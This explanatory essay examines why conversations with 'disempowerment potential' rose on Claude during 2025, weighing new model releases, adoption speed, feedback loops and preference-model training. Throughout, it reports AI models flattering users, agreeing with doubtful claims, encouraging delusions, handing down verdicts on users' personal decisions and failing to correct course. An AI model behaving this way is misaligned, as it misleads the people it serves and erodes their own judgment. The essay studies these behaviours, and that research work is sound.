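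Voice mode launched five days after Claude 4, so monthly figures can't separate their effects. Daily figures would not help much, because the feedback sample contains only about 1,400 conversations a day. Over those five days, the margin of error for a rate of 3% would be about ±0.4 percentage points.

### The case for and against the new models

The main argument that the new models caused the rise is the timing. They also reached many people quickly, since Anthropic offered Sonnet 4 to free users from the first day. Sharma and colleagues expect different AI assistants to produce different levels of disempowerment potential in response to identical requests, because each has its own personality, and the same could be true of successive versions of Claude.

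However, the rate was already rising before May, so Claude 4 can't have started the trend. Sharma and colleagues also argue that a new model should have caused a sudden jump, but the increase took several months. They conclude that the release cannot fully explain the rise.

The rise in vulnerability is another reason to doubt that new models were the cause. That rating doesn't depend on Claude's replies, so a more flattering model would not directly raise it. A new model could have raised it indirectly, for example if its warmer manner led people to mention their panic attacks, but then users' behaviour would have changed too.

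Neither the paper nor Anthropic's post gives rates for each model, which would help show whether the new models caused the rise. Those rates would still need careful interpretation, because subscribers can choose their model. If people in difficulty preferred Opus 4, its conversations would show more disempowerment potential even if it answered exactly as Sonnet 4 did.

A more informative test would compare the models on the same user messages. Anthropic could have Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 each reply to the opening messages of a few thousand conversations from late 2024, then rate the replies. If Sonnet 4 gave many more verdicts and scripts, the change of model would have caused at least part of the rise.

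### Whether slow adoption could look like a gradual rise

The argument from gradualness assumes that people switched to the new models quickly. If they switched slowly, even a large difference between models would appear in the monthly figures as a gradual rise:

overall rate = share on new models × their rate + share on old models × their rate

The table below uses invented rates of 2% for the old models and 4% for the new ones, with a launch on 22 May.

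| | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches at once | 2.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Use of old models halves every 15 days | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Use of old models halves every month | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

The last row looks much like the trend Sharma and colleagues describe, with a sharp increase around June and further growth over the summer. A gradual rise therefore doesn't rule out a single model as the cause.

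But people probably switched faster than that. Sharma and colleagues estimated the mix of models in mid-December from a separate random sample of 200,000 conversations. Sonnet 4.5 accounted for 62% of them, Haiku 4.5 for 22%, and Opus 4.5, which had been available for only about three weeks, for 13%. Anthropic had released all three since 29 September. All older models together made up about 3.5%, including 0.56% for Sonnet 4. If the older models' share fell by the same proportion each day after Sonnet 4.5 came out, it halved roughly every 15 days.

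If people switched to Claude 4 in May as quickly as they switched models in the autumn, the middle row is the best guide. Slow adoption could then have spread the increase over June and July but would have added very little afterwards. The May switch may have been slower or faster, though, and people who rate conversations may not use the same models as everyone else. Still, if the rate kept climbing well after July, something else must have contributed.

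Later releases could also have caused the rise, since several small increases can look like a gradual one. But no release in late summer was an obvious candidate. Opus 4.1, released in August, was an incremental update to a model that only subscribers could use, and Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until the end of September.

### How a new model could change its users

Sharma and colleagues suggest that new models may also have contributed through feedback loops. A release could change who uses Claude, who rates its answers and how people behave in conversation, and these changes could continue for months after everyone has switched to the new model.

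Suppose a new model gives a user better advice about a quarrel with their brother. The user is pleased and returns the next week to ask about their marriage. They recommend Claude to a friend, who has never written code and uses it only for advice. Both click thumbs up more often than they used to. The model has not changed since its release, but by the end of the summer it is answering more personal questions from a different group of people.

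In such a loop, the rise can't be divided cleanly between the model and its users. For example, if users ask for verdicts 30% more often and Claude becomes 30% more likely to grant each request, the number of verdicts rises by 69%. Either change alone would raise it by 30%, so the remaining 9 percentage points come from the two changes combined.

Anthropic describes another loop within a conversation. Users defer to Claude, delegate a judgment and accept the answer without question. Claude goes along with this, which encourages them to defer again. The loop could make individual conversations more severe, but it would raise the monthly rate only if it became more common or stronger over the year.

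A loop across several months would explain the gradual rise better than a change of model alone, and it would also explain why vulnerability rose. But the idea is hard to disprove because it fits almost any delay between a release and an increase. Sharma and colleagues offer it as a possibility and don't test it. One test would be to look at users who kept the same model through the summer. If there was a loop, their conversations should still have changed gradually.

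### Newer models became less sycophantic

Anthropic states that sycophancy has declined across model generations, although it has not disappeared. A decline would be evidence against the idea that new models caused the rise by flattering users more.

The clearest figures for 2025 come from a post about user wellbeing that Anthropic published that December. In an automated test, one Claude model plays a user in a potentially worrying situation and talks to the model under test for dozens of exchanges. Another model then grades the conversation. For both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, the three 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1. These scores are relative, so they don't show how often any model flattered a real user.

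They also don't settle what happened in June. The comparison starts with Opus 4.1, which came out in August, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were more sycophantic than the models they replaced in May. Sycophancy can decline across generations overall even if one version is slightly worse than its predecessor.

If people switched to Sonnet 4.5 at the speed estimated above, it and Haiku 4.5 handled about half of October's conversations. If disempowerment potential had been proportional to the sycophancy scores, and Sonnet 4 had scored about the same as Opus 4.1, the new models would have cut October's rate by 35–43% compared with what it would otherwise have been. Sharma and colleagues describe no such fall. Actualized reality distortion did partly decline after its August peak, and models that encouraged delusions less may have contributed, but any decline in September came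 before Sonnet 4.5.

Other tests suggest that the newer models still often failed to correct course once a conversation had gone wrong. Anthropic took older conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and had new models continue them from the middle. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It emphasized pushback when training Haiku 4.5, which users sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

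Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations from after the study period. The researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. A classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

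Claude's rate of sycophantic answers was 18% in conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't. This makes the ratings of disempowerment potential harder to interpret, because they treat pushback as a sign that the user is still thinking independently. Someone who objects until Claude changes its answer may be exercising their own judgment, or may be making Claude more likely to agree with them for the rest of the conversation.

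Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships based on these patterns and used them to train Opus 4.7. In tests that continued conversations where older models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. The result supports the claim of a continuing decline, but it doesn't provide rates for 2025 models.

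### How sycophancy could fall while disempowerment potential rose

Sycophancy tests usually give each model comparable scenarios, so they measure how the models differ. The monthly trend also depends on what users ask. Claude could therefore give a better answer to every question and still have more conversations with disempowerment potential if people ask it more risky questions.

The unit of measurement matters too. Suppose that a conversation counts as moderate once Claude has agreed with three doubtful claims, and that Claude agrees with each claim independently of the others. The figures are invented:

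| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful claims per conversation | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that Claude agrees with each one | 20% | 15% |
| Conversations with at least three agreements | 5.8% | 18.0% |

Sycophancy per reply falls by a quarter, but the share of conversations that reach the threshold triples. The tests with half-finished conversations show that, in practice, replies are not independent. Once Claude has agreed twice that a colleague is plotting against the user, it is probably more likely to agree a third time.

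Anthropic found a similar gap between single replies and whole conversations in its tests on suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 56% of the longer scenarios. Opus 4.5 reached 98.6% and 86%, respectively. The two tests use different material, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a model can do very well on single messages and much worse over a whole conversation. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

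A third reason is that two of the three distortions don't require flattery. In one example from the rating instructions, a user wants to study art, but their parents want them to study engineering. The AI replies that the parents are right and the user should listen to them. That answer is the opposite of sycophantic, but it counts as moderate value judgment distortion because the AI is very confident about a major decision that belongs to the user.

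Making a model franker could even raise this kind of rating. A model trained not to tell people what they want to hear may bluntly tell them they were wrong, when under the instructions it would be better to ask what matters to them. A model that writes better messages may also lead more people to send its drafts unchanged, which would increase action distortion potential even if sycophancy stayed the same.

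Sycophancy is most relevant to reality distortion, which had the highest rates in the feedback sample, so less sycophancy should have slowed the trend. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient" because users also contribute to disempowerment by handing over their judgment.

### Whether training rewards disempowering answers

New models might also have become more disempowering because users liked disempowering answers and Anthropic trained on their preferences. Anthropic lists human feedback among the methods it used to train Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Conversations with disempowerment potential received more thumbs up than average, and Sharma and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could create a bad incentive.

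The researchers tested part of this idea with a preference model, which scores possible answers as a stand-in for human judgment during training. If it gives higher scores to answers that take decisions away from users, training will tend to produce more such answers.

The researchers had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer. Haiku 4.5 then answered each one ten times, with instructions to be as validating and directive as possible. The researchers kept 360 of the conversations that most reliably drew disempowering answers. Sonnet 4.5 then answered each kept conversation 32 times without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported disempowerment.

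To see what the preference model would encourage, they used a method called best-of-N sampling. It takes N answers to the same message and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger selection. If a share p of the possible answers is disempowering, the chance that the chosen answer is disempowering depends on what the preference model rewards:

- always prefers disempowering answers: 1 − (1 − p)^N
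- always avoids them: p^N
- has no preference either way: p

With p at 40% and N at 4, for example, these come to 87%, 3% and 40%.

Sharma and colleagues compared a standard preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, with the two extremes. Even when it chose from up to 32 answers, the standard model did not substantially raise or lower the rate of disempowering answers.

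It did score the disempowering answer higher in some cases. In one conversation, a parent asks whether to let a screaming three-year-old watch ten more minutes of television. Both answers advise the parent to keep to the limit. One gives firm instructions and scores 1.246, while the other adds that the parent knows their child best and scores 0.559. Sharma and colleagues chose this example to show that such cases exist, so it isn't typical of the whole set. It also shows how slight the difference between the two categories can be, and many parents would reasonably prefer the first answer.

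The experiment gives no sign that this preference model strongly pushes Claude towards disempowerment. It also suggests that training with it would do little to reduce disempowerment.

However, the result does little to explain the rise in 2025. The answers came from Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released four months after Claude 4, and the preference model was the same size. A preference model used for Claude 4 might have rewarded different answers. To explain a change over time, the researchers would need to compare preference models from several generations, but they tested only one standard model.

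The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers chose them for being unusually likely to draw disempowering answers. A preference model could be neutral on these prompts and still favour a confident verdict in an ordinary conversation about a user's sister. The grader was inconsistent as well. If it correctly classified 80% of disempowering answers and 80% of the others, a true shift of 10 percentage points would appear as 6, so a nearly flat result could be consistent with a modest preference in either direction.

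Selecting among finished answers also only roughly imitates training, which changes the model itself and uses other material, such as examples written to match a description of Claude's intended character. The experiment scored one reply at a time, so it could not show whether a preference model rewards answers that bring a user back with another personal question, which the feedback loop would require.
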